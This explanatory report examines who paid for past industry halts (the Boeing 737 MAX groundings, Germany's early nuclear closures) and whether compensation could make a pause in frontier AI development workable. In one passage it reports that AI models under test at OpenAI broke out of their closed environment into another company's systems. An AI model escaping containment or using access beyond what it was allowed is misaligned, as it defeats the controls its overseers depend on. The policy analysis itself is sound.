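# Compensating Halted Firms: Who Paid for Past Industry Halts, and Whether a Promise of Payment Could Make an AI Pause Workable

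## What does it mean to compensate a halted firm, and why does it matter for pausing AI?

A halt is a stop to an activity. A government may order it or a firm may choose it, and it may last a few weeks or be permanent. Aviation regulators halted flights of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, Canada halted cod fishing off Newfoundland in 1992, and Germany passed a law that closed its nuclear power stations early. Many people thought these halts were right, but each one cost somebody a lot of money.

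Even a halt with a good reason behind it causes a loss, which is often passed from one party to another. An airline that cannot fly an aircraft still owes the lease on it and will try to recover the cost from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may pass some of that cost on to its shareholders or suppliers, and passengers pay a little more for the remaining seats. If a government contributes money, taxpayers bear part of the cost.

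Compensation means money or an equivalent benefit that someone gives to a party because a halt caused it a loss. People who expect to bear such a loss have reasons to resist the halt before it starts, evade it while it is in force, or sue, and compensation is one way to weaken those reasons. Another argument for compensation is that a firm that stops for everyone's benefit should not have to pay for that benefit alone. One objection is that the firm had no claim to profits from a dangerous product, and that payment rewards it for creating the danger.

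Compensation for halted firms has become a practical question in AI. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) asked the US government to help develop the means to slow their industry. A slowdown would cost those companies money, and probably their investors, chip suppliers and customers too.

### Obeying a halt and accepting it

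Compliance means doing what the halt requires, including reporting honestly and not evading it. Legitimacy means that those affected, the courts and the public accept that the authority was right to impose the halt and that it shared the costs fairly.

A firm can comply with an order it thinks unjust. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew two of them from all users in June 2026 after a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic contested the directive while obeying it. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conversely, a skipper may agree that cod stocks need time to recover and still land a few boxes at night because a payment on the boat is due on Friday.

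The distinction matters for compensation because a payment could secure compliance without legitimacy. Money may give a firm enough reason to follow the rules while the public concludes that the government has bribed the firm. Different groups also judge legitimacy differently, and a payment that leads shareholders to accept a halt may annoy the taxpayers who fund it.

According to *Obeying the Law in America*, studies of everyday behaviour find that people usually obey the law for ethical reasons rather than from fear of punishment. They regard the authority as legitimate, or they think the conduct itself is wrong. If the same were true of firms, a halt that looked unfair would be harder to enforce even with heavy penalties. But the studies looked at paying income tax and stopping at red lights, and a company with shareholders, a legal department and a competitor may well decide differently.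 The finding is therefore a reason to look at both properties, but not much more.

### How to sort the cases

Halts differ so much that comparing them by the size of the payment alone tells us little. A few questions help.

The party that an order names may not be the one that loses most. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, they stopped airlines that had not designed the plane, and a fishing ban idles processing plants as well as boats.

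Halts also differ in who is at fault. A supplier may have sold a defective product, or the halted firm may have been careless. Sometimes no single party is to blame, as when many boats together exhaust a fish stock, or when a parliament changes its mind about a technology. The authority can be at fault too. Perez argues that a legal power to stop something must come with rules on who is accountable when a stop fails, comes too late, or turns out to have been wrong.

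Who paid is a separate question from who was at fault, since they are not always the same party. When someone pays, it is usually the supplier, the state or an insurer. Often nobody pays, and the loss stays with whoever first bore it.

A payment also covers some losses and not others. Lost profit is what the firm would have earned without the halt. Stranded investment is money already spent on assets that the halt makes useless or less valuable. Wages may continue or stop during the halt. Upkeep is the cost of keeping an idle operation able to restart.

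Finally, payments differ in timing. An advance promise commits the payer, before a halt, to cover specified losses if the halt occurs. After-the-fact aid is decided on only once the halt has begun or ended, as with Canada's aid to cod fishers. Germany settled what it owed its nuclear operators only after a ruling by its constitutional court. The same sum can have quite different effects in the two cases, since only a promise can affect how a firm behaves before the halt. A promise may make the firm less inclined to fight the rules, but it may also make the firm less careful. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

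Any of these payments can take a form other than cash. This relief in kind covers credits, longer deadlines, rights that the holder can sell, and permission to keep selling existing products.

### A paint maker that has to stop

Suppose a small paint maker earns a profit of 10 a month, in any unit of money, and a regulator stops production for six months. The firm still has to spend 4 a month on rent, a guard, and an engineer who keeps the vats from seizing up. It goes from gaining 10 a month to losing 4, so the halt costs it 14 a month, or 84 in total.

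| What the firm gets | Worth over six months | Loss the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 84 |
| Cash for upkeep | 24 | 60 |
| Cash for lost profit | 60 | 24 |
| Cash for both | 84 | 0 |
| Insurance for both, after a two-month wait | 56 | 28 |
| Permission to sell an old product that brings in 6 a month | 36 | 48 |

Cash for upkeep is a small payment in the table, but it may decide whether the firm survives. Say the paint maker has 12 in the bank and loses 4 a month. Without help, it runs out of money after three months. If the government waits until month seven to give it 24, the firm will already be bankrupt, but a bank might lend against an advance promise of the same 24 in month one. If the old product is safe, permission to sell it works slightly better still, because it turns the monthly loss of 4 into a gain of 2 and costs the taxpayer nothing.

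Stranded investment needs more care. Imagine that the firm has just spent 30 on a machine that can make only the forbidden paint. After a temporary halt the machine still works, and the loss is mostly one of time. After a permanent halt it is scrap. But a government that paid for the machine and also for all the profit the machine would ever have brought in would usually be paying twice, because the firm was going to recover the 30 out of that profit. (It depends on whether the profit figure already has the cost of the machine taken out of it, which is the sort of thing that accountants and lawyers argue about for years.)

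The 84 does not include the staff's losses. If the paint maker lays off workers who together earned 8 a month, they lose 48 over the six months, and a payment can fully compensate the firm even if they receive nothing.

### A pause held in reserve

A standby pause is a pause in frontier AI development whose rules, triggers and enforcement governments settle beforehand, to use only if they need it. The nearest published idea is the "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting on demand, which Barnett and Scher want in place even though there is no consensus on whether to halt. A standby pause might stop any of three activities: training, which is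 the computation that produces or improves a model; internal use, in which a company runs its own models, above all to automate research on the next ones; and sales, which give customers access. The choice depends on the danger. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that once someone has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training does little, and authorities have to control how people run the model. It also concludes that the means of enforcement have to exist before anyone needs them, starting with a record of where the specialised chips are.

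Employees of the AI companies made a similar request on 28 July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories in one copy and over 1,300 in a later count by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports a recent example of the danger, when OpenAI disclosed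 that models under test had broken out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, and some who signed have doubts about ever doing so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

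### Which losses a pause would cause

The published proposals differ greatly in what they would stop, and so in what they would cost a developer. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on that model and similar ones, withhold them from release, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and hold back related publications. This would reduce the developer's present income as well as its future income.

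The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would instead require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, so training would stop while existing models kept earning money. *The Closing Window* (2026) would also let people keep using existing systems unless they are catastrophically dangerous. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in September 2026, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would forbid developers to train, modify or fine-tune systems above a set computing threshold, or to deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Developers under these schemes would be in roughly the same position as the paint maker that may still sell its old product. That permission is relief in kind, whatever the drafters call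 it. It is less clear how long the income would last, particularly if competitors abroad keep improving their models.

Fault is harder to assign here than in the paint factory case. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, other developers also pause similar work, even though their own models haven't failed. Each of these developers is in a similar position to an airline with a grounded aircraft, but it is not obviously blameless, since it pauses only because its model resembles the one that failed.

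A halted AI company could also fall behind its competitors, a loss the paint maker did not face, or at least not on this scale. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had this loss in mind when they wrote of competitive pressure. They wanted a way to bind everyone at once, and their statement contains no request for money. If that were possible, much of the competitive loss would disappear without any payment, leaving idle equipment, delayed products and lost returns that investors had counted on. If a pause bound only American companies, they would bear those losses and also lose ground to foreign rivals, and it is far from clear that anyone could put a price on that.

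As of early December 2026, no US law provides for any of this. Six technology executives signed an accord on AI with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Several bills would create a power to halt. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, though Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A legislature that creates such a power can set the terms of payment in the same law,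 before anyone knows which company will have to stop. If it doesn't, a developer ordered to halt can only lobby for aid or go to court.

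## Who paid when the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded?

Boeing paid most of the cost when regulators stopped airlines from flying the 737 MAX, which it had designed and built. The US grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, after the crashes of a Lion Air jet in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet that March killed 346 people. Authorities in other countries issued similar orders. Airlines could no longer use aircraft they had bought or leased, and Boeing could no longer deliver new ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lifted its order in late 2020, though a few countries kept theirs beyond the end of 2021. Boeing compensated its customers one by one, under private agreements that took years to finish.

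### What the $18.6 billion covered

On 29 January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. Less than half of that was for the airlines. FlightGlobal (2020) divides the estimate into $8.3 billion of concessions to customers, $6.3 billion of added cost to build 737s, and $4 billion of "abnormal production costs".

Only the concessions are compensation. Boeing recorded $5.6 billion for them in July 2019 and added another $2.6 billion with its annual results (Boeing 2020). (The two figures do not add up to $8.3 billion because of rounding.) Boeing took the expected loss into its accounts at once, which paid the airlines nothing, and then negotiated with each airline over what it would actually hand over.

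The remaining $10.3 billion was the cost of Boeing's own factory. Of this, $6.3 billion was added to the cost of building the planes, which Boeing spreads over a large planned number of aircraft, so it lowers the profit on each 737 for years and never appears as a single loss. The other $4 billion covers a production line that stood idle and then restarted slowly, much like the paint maker's upkeep. Boeing kept building the MAX throughout 2019. It had about 400 finished jets parked in Washington state and Texas when it suspended production in January 2020, according to CBS News' *Boeing Reports First Annual Loss In 22 Years, Amid 737 Max Crisis* (2020). Apart from $100 million for a victims' fund, the estimate excluded what Boeing would owe the families of the dead.

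| Cost to Boeing | Estimate of January 2020 | What Boeing recorded later |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions to customers | $8.3 billion | About $8.8 billion, after changes in 2020 to 2022 |
| Added cost of building 737s | $6.3 billion | Hard to separate from the pandemic, which also cut production |
| Abnormal production costs | About $4 billion | $4.5 billion in 2020 and 2021 |
| Storage, pilot training, software and similar | Not included | $0.9 billion in 2019 to 2021 |

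The January estimate assumed that the aircraft would fly again by the middle of 2020. The US ban lasted months longer, but Boeing (2022) raised the estimate for customers by only $0.5 billion in 2020 and trimmed it slightly in 2021. The pandemic is the likely reason, because an airline with hardly any passengers doesn't lose much when it is short of aircraft and so has less to claim. The amounts in the table add up to a little over $20 billion, but the total is rough.

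Shareholders bore much of this cost. Boeing lost $636 million in 2019 after making $10.5 billion in 2018, and it borrowed to get through the grounding, although it still paid $4.6 billion in dividends in 2019. Taxpayers bore some of the cost too, since a company that loses money pays less tax. In 2020 a pandemic relief law also let Boeing set its losses against earlier profits that had been taxed at 35%, which was worth about $1.2 billion to the company. The grounding was only one of several causes of the 2020 loss, so it is hard to say how much of that relief resulted from it.

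### How a concession works

A concession is anything of value the manufacturer gives a customer to settle a claim. It can be cash, but it is often a lower price on the customer's next aircraft.

American Airlines is the best-documented case from 2019. It said the grounding had cut its pre-tax income for the year by at least $540 million. In January 2020 it reached a confidential settlement with Boeing for its 2019 losses (Schlangenstein, 2020, *American Settles With Boeing for Massive Income Hit From the 737 Max*). American expected to receive substantially all of the benefit over several years, as lower costs for its grounded aircraft and future deliveries. The two companies left losses after 2019 for further talks. Southwest Airlines had already settled its own 2019 claim, and Aeromexico announced an agreement on the same day as American.

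Discounts suited Boeing because it was short of cash, but they are worth less to an airline than the same sum paid at once. For example, $100 of discounts received in four equal yearly instalments, starting a year from now, is worth about $83 today to an airline that borrows at 8%. The airline also has to keep buying from Boeing to get the discounts, which is presumably another reason Boeing favoured them.

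At the end of 2021 Boeing still owed MAX customers $2.9 billion. It had agreed terms for $2.2 billion, of which it expected to settle $1.0 billion through lower payments at delivery, $1.0 billion in cash and the rest through other concessions. It was negotiating the remaining $0.7 billion. At the end of 2022, almost four years after the ban, Boeing still had $0.3 billion left to negotiate. Some customers also asked to take their aircraft later or to cancel orders. A later delivery could be worth as much as a discount to an airline with too many seats in 2021.

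Confidentiality probably helped Boeing too, because an airline that knew American's terms would have asked for the same. But nobody outside the deal can compare what American received with the $540 million it lost. The $8.8 billion is the total Boeing gave up, and we can learn very little from it about whether any particular airline recovered its losses.

### The airlines' share of the criminal settlement

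In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the conditions in which a part of the flight controls could operate. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing would pay a penalty of $243.6 million, put $500 million into a fund for the crash victims' families, and pay $1.77 billion to airlines that had bought the MAX. The department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement.

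Boeing had already set aside the whole $1.77 billion, and payments it had already made to airlines counted towards it, so it should not be added to the $8.8 billion. The airlines did gain more assurance of being paid, because prosecutors could revive the charge if Boeing failed to pay.

They did revive it, for a different reason. In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay another $243.6 million, subject to a judge's approval. The Justice Department (2024) wrote to the families that this time the plea agreement would rule out restitution to Boeing's airline customers, because the court had not found that the crime had directly harmed the airlines.

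A milder deal then replaced the plea. In May 2025 the Justice Department and Boeing agreed in principle that Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including a further $445 million for the families, and that the department would drop the fraud charge, according to Fortune (2025). In the resulting two-year agreement, the department set the total penalty at $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid in 2021.

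### The shorter grounding of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug failed in mid-flight on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Nobody was seriously injured, but the FAA grounded the model for about a month. *Boeing Compensates Airlines for 737 MAX Groundings* (Brooks, 2024) reports that Boeing paid Alaska $160 million in cash and that the airline expected more. United Airlines, the largest operator of the MAX 9, had nearly 500 Boeing jets on order and took credits on future purchases instead. The amount United received for the grounding alone is hard to estimate because the terms are confidential and the agreements also covered late deliveries of another model, the MAX 10.

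Boeing's *Liabilities, Commitments and Contingencies* lists a $443 million charge for this grounding, after insurance. In the same quarter, Boeing raised its estimate of what it owed MAX customers by $510 million. If insurers covered the difference, they paid only about $67 million. The charge did not grow later in 2024, and Boeing's *Segment and Revenue Information* shows no further charge for 2025.

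Boeing settled much faster this time. A month's loss is easier to calculate than twenty months', and both sides had recent practice.

### Who was left out

The people who fly and build the aircraft had much weaker claims than the companies that buy it. American said it would voluntarily share about $30 million of its settlement with employees through its profit-sharing programme, less than 6% of the income the airline said it had lost. Pilots whose pay depends on hours flown had no purchase contract with Boeing under which to claim, and some sued.

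Suppliers did better at first. For most of 2019, Boeing kept building aircraft it could not deliver and buying parts for them, which in effect supported its suppliers through the halt. Transport Topics' *Grounded Jet Sends Boeing to First Annual Loss in Two Decades* reports that layoffs followed at suppliers when Boeing stopped production. The $8.3 billion was meant for customers, not suppliers.

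Boeing's customers did not always get what they wanted either. The Polish airline LOT joined the families of the dead in asking a federal appeals court to enforce their rights as crime victims against the government's 2021 settlement with Boeing. The court refused in December 2023, agreeing with the trial judge that courts could not rewrite the settlement, but it left the petitioners free to come back at a later stage of the case.

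The families' claims are different because their loss came from the crashes, not the grounding. Boeing had set aside $100 million for victims before prosecutors acted, but the $500 million and the later $445 million both came out of the criminal case. The families could also sue Boeing, and anything they won in court would be on top of these sums. By contrast, the airlines were already due to receive billions before anyone had charged Boeing with a crime.

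### Why the airlines obeyed and why Boeing paid

Compensation cannot explain why airlines stopped flying the MAX in March 2019. American, only the second US carrier to settle, reached its agreement nearly ten months later. Airlines may well have guessed that Boeing would eventually pay, and this may have made them complain less about the ban. But flying the aircraft was illegal and would have been almost impossible to hide, so it is hard to imagine any airline continuing, whatever Boeing had offered.

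So a halt can get full compliance without an advance promise of payment when a violation would be obvious. The grounding is weak evidence about halts that firms can evade secretly, and a training run in a data centre is much easier to hide than a jet at an airport gate.

Boeing had both a legal and a commercial reason to pay the airlines. Its fault gave them a claim, and without that it would have had far less reason to pay. But Boeing recorded the first $5.6 billion eighteen months before it admitted to any crime, and it paid Alaska within three months of the door plug failure. It also had customers to keep. Its order book stood at $463 billion at the end of 2019, mostly for aircraft that airlines had not yet received, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said that customers still wanted the MAX, though he would never call the discussions cordial. Discounts on future aircraft make sense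 for a seller that wants to keep its buyers. The pattern of who got paid also fits this explanation, since pilots and suppliers lost income through the same fault but had no orders to withhold.

Making the party at fault pay is supposed to make it more careful. Boeing had given up about $7 billion to MAX customers by the end of 2022, yet a door plug came off one of its planes in 2024 and the Justice Department found its safeguards against fraud inadequate. Boeing's record might have been worse without the payments, and one company's record cannot show whether such payments generally make firms more careful.

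### Would an AI developer be Boeing or an airline?

Who pays for a halt depends on what sets it off. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI would have been in Boeing's position, bearing its own losses and possibly facing claims from business customers that had built products on its models. Few people would think taxpayers should compensate it, and a promise of payment would probably have to exclude such a case.

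A developer that pauses under Alaga and Schuett's scheme because a competitor's model failed is closer to an airline, but it would have more trouble getting compensated. Boeing had reason to pay American, which had a claim as a customer and might order more aircraft. The halted developer bought nothing from the competitor whose model failed, and the competitor has no wish to keep it in business. Prosecutors might force a payment, as they did in 2021, but the 2024 plea agreement makes that look doubtful. If the airlines that owned the grounded aircraft could not count as directly harmed by Boeing's crime, a developer that only trains similar models would find it even harder to qualify.

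A precautionary pause, ordered before any model has done serious harm, would be even less like the Boeing case. With no party at fault to bill, each developer would bear its own loss unless the government chose to pay or a court ordered it to.

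## What did Germany have to pay for closing its nuclear plants early?

Germany agreed in March 2021 to pay its four nuclear operators about €2.43 billion for closing their plants earlier than it had once promised. The operators had reportedly claimed about €19 billion. Unlike Boeing, they had not sold a defective product. Parliament had changed the rules for a legal business three times in under ten years, and the operators' compensation depended on which of those changes had given them an interest a court would protect.

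### From the 2002 deal to the 2011 law

In 2001 the federal government and the electricity companies agreed to phase out nuclear power, and parliament made the agreement law in 2002. The law gave each plant an allowance, a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, and the plant had to close once it had used this up. The law set no closing dates, and companies could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. The government calculated the allowances from an operating life of 32 years per plant, a period that Germany's highest court later described as important for recovering a plant's cost and earning an adequate profit (Federal Constitutional Court, *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, 2016). Together the allowances came to about 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), or roughly 262 years of output from one average plant.

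RWE, one of the four operators, also received an electricity allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that would never run again. In return, it dropped a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its licence application. It could use the allowance only by generating the electricity at other plants.

The government that took office in 2009 wanted to keep nuclear power for longer, as a "bridging technology". In late 2010 parliament added about 1,804 TWh to the allowances, which gave the plants an average of 12 more years, and the extension came into force on 14 December.

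Three months later, on 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck Japan and three reactor cores melted down at the Fukushima plant. Within a week the German government had announced a moratorium, and state authorities had ordered the oldest plants to shut for three months. A law that came into force on 6 August then cancelled the 2010 allowances and gave every plant a closing date for the first time. The seven oldest plants and Krümmel, a newer plant that was already idle, immediately lost the right to produce electricity. The rest were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

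### Why the closures were not an expropriation

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law before the Federal Constitutional Court. German law normally bars state-owned companies from bringing such a case, but the judges made an exception for Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, because it had no other way to challenge a statute. EnBW, the other operator, did not contest the shutdown. The state of Baden-Württemberg, which the Greens governed, owned 45% of EnBW, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016).

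The operators argued that the law had expropriated them. The German constitution always requires compensation for expropriation, so winning this point would have given them their strongest claim to payment.

The judges rejected the expropriation claim. They held that a government expropriates only when it takes ownership away from someone and also acquires the property, for itself or for somebody else. A government that takes a field to build a road ends up with the field, but closing the reactors gave the government no property, and the operators still owned them and the land underneath. The judges reasoned that governments often want to get rid of a thing because it is harmful, and have no use for it themselves, as with a ban on importing certain breeds of dog. If every such measure counted as expropriation, the public would have to pay whenever it stopped something dangerous. American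 courts use a different test.

The judges therefore treated the 2011 law as one that sets the "content and limits" of property. The state usually doesn't have to compensate owners for such a law, but the burden on owners must be proportionate to the public benefit, and the law must treat similar owners alike and respect what owners had good reason to rely on. When a law destroys a specific property interest, parliament must consider with particular care whether it is fair to pay nothing, taking into account how far the owner is responsible for the problem.

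The law passed this test on most points. The operators' best argument was that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors, and that the same parliament had found the risk acceptable only months earlier. The judges largely accepted these facts, but held that whether to tolerate a high-risk technology is a political decision that depends heavily on public acceptance, so parliament could respond to an event that changed only the public's awareness of the risk. They added that a wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden reversal that makes protected investments worthless, but that in this case there was also a weighty health and safety reason.

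The judges held that nuclear plants had only weak protection as property, because they supply the whole population, they can cause extreme harm, and nobody had solved the problem of their waste. They also held that an operating licence is not property, and that the constitution does not protect the prospect of revenue and profit.

### Why the 2010 allowances earned nothing

The cancelled 2010 allowances were by far the largest loss. They were nearly twice what the plants had left of their 2002 allowances, and the judges let parliament cancel them without compensation.

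Parliament had granted the operators the right to generate extra electricity for reasons of energy, climate and economic policy, not in return for any particular investment or to make up for some other restriction. It could therefore withdraw that right for political reasons too. The moratorium came three months after the extension law took effect, too soon for the operators to have reorganised their business around another 12 years of operation. Their interests also had to be weighed against a large reduction in risk, because each plant would run for 12 years less on average.

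A rough calculation suggests how much this saved. Germany eventually paid €33.22 per megawatt-hour for other lost electricity. At that price, the 2010 allowances would have cost nearly €60 billion. That figure is too high because the operators would have earned much of the money in the 2020s and 2030s, so it would have been worth less to them in 2011. But even a fraction of it would exceed the total Germany paid.

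### The two points on which the operators won

The 2002 allowances, by contrast, compensated the operators for losing their earlier right to run their plants with no time limit. The judges regarded the allowances as a transitional arrangement that parliament had designed for companies to rely on. Parliament could cut such an arrangement short only if leaving it in place would seriously harm the public, not merely because it had changed its assessment of the risk.

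The closing dates left two companies with electricity allowances they could not use up. Vattenfall would lose about 46 TWh, which was 30% of its original allowance and about two-thirds of what it still had at the end of 2010. RWE would lose between 36 and 42 TWh, mostly from the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance. That was only 5% to 6% of its original total, but about four years of output from one plant. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the parties disagreed about how close to full capacity the remaining plants could run but agreed that both companies would have allowances left over.

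RWE and Vattenfall could in theory have sold the surplus to competitors, but only E.ON and EnBW had spare capacity to use it. Those two could therefore largely dictate the price, and the judges thought it unreasonable to make RWE and Vattenfall depend on them.

This also meant the law treated competitors unequally without good reason. Krümmel had to close after 27 years of operation, although the government had meant to preserve the 32-year standard and largely did so for every other plant. The government had not cited any specific safety defect at Krümmel. Equal treatment would have placed little burden on the public, because the two companies' lost electricity came to about eight and a half years of output from one plant, out of the 262 years that the 2002 law had allowed.

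The operators also won on investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. They had no right to the extension itself, but parliament had encouraged them to invest, and they had no reason to expect it to reverse course within the same term. For example, RWE and E.ON told the court that without the extension, Biblis A would have closed in mid-2011 and its owner would not have upgraded it.

The judges protected this spending only if it fell between two dates. On 28 October 2010 the lower house of parliament, the Bundestag, voted for the extension, and on 16 March 2011 the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. A company that had invested earlier, on the strength of a coalition agreement or a draft bill, had done so at its own risk. (A promise to AI developers might need cut-off dates of the same kind.)

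The judges ruled that if a company was compensated for electricity it could not produce, it could not also claim the money it had spent to produce that electricity, because that would pay it twice for the same loss. The paint maker's machine raised the same issue, and this ruling settled the accountants' argument.

The judges let parliament choose the form of compensation. It could let certain plants run longer, make the allowances easier to sell on fair terms, or pay cash. Any cash had to be adequate but could be less than the full value. The closing dates stayed in force while parliament corrected the law, which it had to do by 30 June 2018.

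### Five more years to a settlement

On the day of the judgment, both sides claimed some success. Barbara Hendricks, the environment minister, said that the companies' "billion-euro demands are done for" (Wehrmann, 2016, *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit*). Patrick Graichen, who ran the think tank Agora Energiewende, expected qualifying losses of €1 billion to €2 billion at most.

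Parliament passed an amendment in July 2018, just after the deadline. Because the European Union restricts subsidies to companies, the amendment would take effect only when the European Commission approved it or stated in a binding way that approval was unnecessary. A Commission department sent a letter with an informal view that approval was unnecessary. The environment ministry took this as sufficient and announced that the law was in force.

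In an order of 29 September 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court held that an expressly non-binding letter could not be a binding statement (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The compensation scheme that Germany had treated as law for more than two years had therefore never taken effect.

The judges added that the scheme would have been unconstitutional anyway. It made payment depend on whether a company had tried to sell its unused allowances on adequate terms, but the company could not know beforehand which terms would count as adequate, so it had to accept a bad price or risk getting nothing. The amendment was also too vague about Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, two plants that Vattenfall owned jointly with E.ON.

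The government then gave up on a general formula and negotiated a contract with all four operators, which they signed on 25 March 2021. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* reports the sums, and the Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, the environment ministry's summary of the talks, breaks them down. The table compares these sums with the losses that World Nuclear News reported in 2016. The RWE loss figure is an analysts' estimate, and the other two are the companies' own.

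| Company | Loss reported in 2016 | Paid for unused 2002 allowances | Paid for wasted investments | Total paid | Share of reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €4.7 billion | €1,425 million | None | €1,425 million | 30% |
| RWE | €6.0 billion | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million | 15% |
| E.ON | €8.0 billion | None | €42.5 million | €42.5 million | 0.5% |
| EnBW | None reported | None | €80 million | €80 million | – |
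| All four | €18.7 billion | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,428 million | 13% |

The price of €33.22 per megawatt-hour was based on market conditions at the time of the deal. The contract, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), also shows that the judges were right about the buyers. E.ON refused to pay Vattenfall more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour for allowances from Krümmel, less than half the official price. E.ON bought 13 TWh at that price, and the government paid the remaining €19.30 per megawatt-hour.

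E.ON gained more than its €42.5 million in compensation. It had been buying allowances from the company that ran Krümmel, which it half owned. Under the contract, half of the plant's unused allowance counted as E.ON's own, and E.ON was due a refund of what it had paid. This relief in kind cost taxpayers nothing directly.

The payments also covered any claim to interest since August 2011 and any tax the companies would owe on the money. If an operator sued again over the phaseout, it would lose its compensation or have to pay it back with interest.

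### The end of Vattenfall's arbitration

The contract also ended a case that Vattenfall had brought against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. The case was before the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body that arbitrates disputes between foreign investors and governments. E.ON and RWE could not bring such a case against their own government. Germany maintained that EU law bars investors from one member state from using such a tribunal against another. Vattenfall disagreed, and the contract records both positions without resolving the question.

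Vattenfall's arbitration against Germany began in 2012. By 4 March 2021, the day before the ministries and operators announced their deal, the tribunal had issued its 47th procedural order, but it never awarded anything. Each side agreed to pay its own lawyers and half of the tribunal's costs. The arbitration may have made Germany more willing to settle, but it does not seem to have raised the price Vattenfall received, since RWE got the same price per megawatt-hour without having an arbitration to give up.

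### What happened to the €19 billion

The companies hoped for about €19 billion, a figure from the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and Germany paid about 13% of that. The constitutional court was deciding only whether the law was valid, so the companies would have had to seek the money in separate civil suits, according to Wehrmann (2016), in *Nuclear exit compensation for utilities / Energy spin-offs enter MDAX*.

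Much of the gap comes from E.ON, which reported the largest loss but could use up its 2002 allowances at its remaining plants. Nearly all of its loss must therefore have come from the cancelled extension. The operators might not have earned the full sum anyway, because wholesale electricity prices had fallen, as Heinz Smital of Greenpeace pointed out in 2016.

Svenja Schulze, the environment minister in 2021, stressed that the price was far below the original demands, but it was also above Graichen's upper estimate. Five more years of bad drafting may have raised the price, or Graichen may have guessed low.

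### The three-month order

The shutdown order of March 2011 is the part of the German case most like a temporary pause in AI development, because it was supposed to last only three months. The operators obeyed immediately, and courts later found the order illegal.

The federal government had decided on the moratorium, but state authorities had to carry it out. On 18 March 2011 Hesse ordered RWE to shut both reactors at Biblis. RWE complied, but it was the only operator to challenge its order in court. Hesse's highest administrative court ruled in RWE's favour on 27 February 2013, according to Dorn's 2013 question to the state government, *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig*. Hesse had issued the order without the legally required hearing and justification, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*. The Federal Administrative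 Court rejected Hesse's appeal that December.

By then the 2011 law had closed Biblis permanently, so RWE could win only money. The operators' claims over the moratorium totaled €875 million, including €235 million from RWE and €261 million from EnBW.

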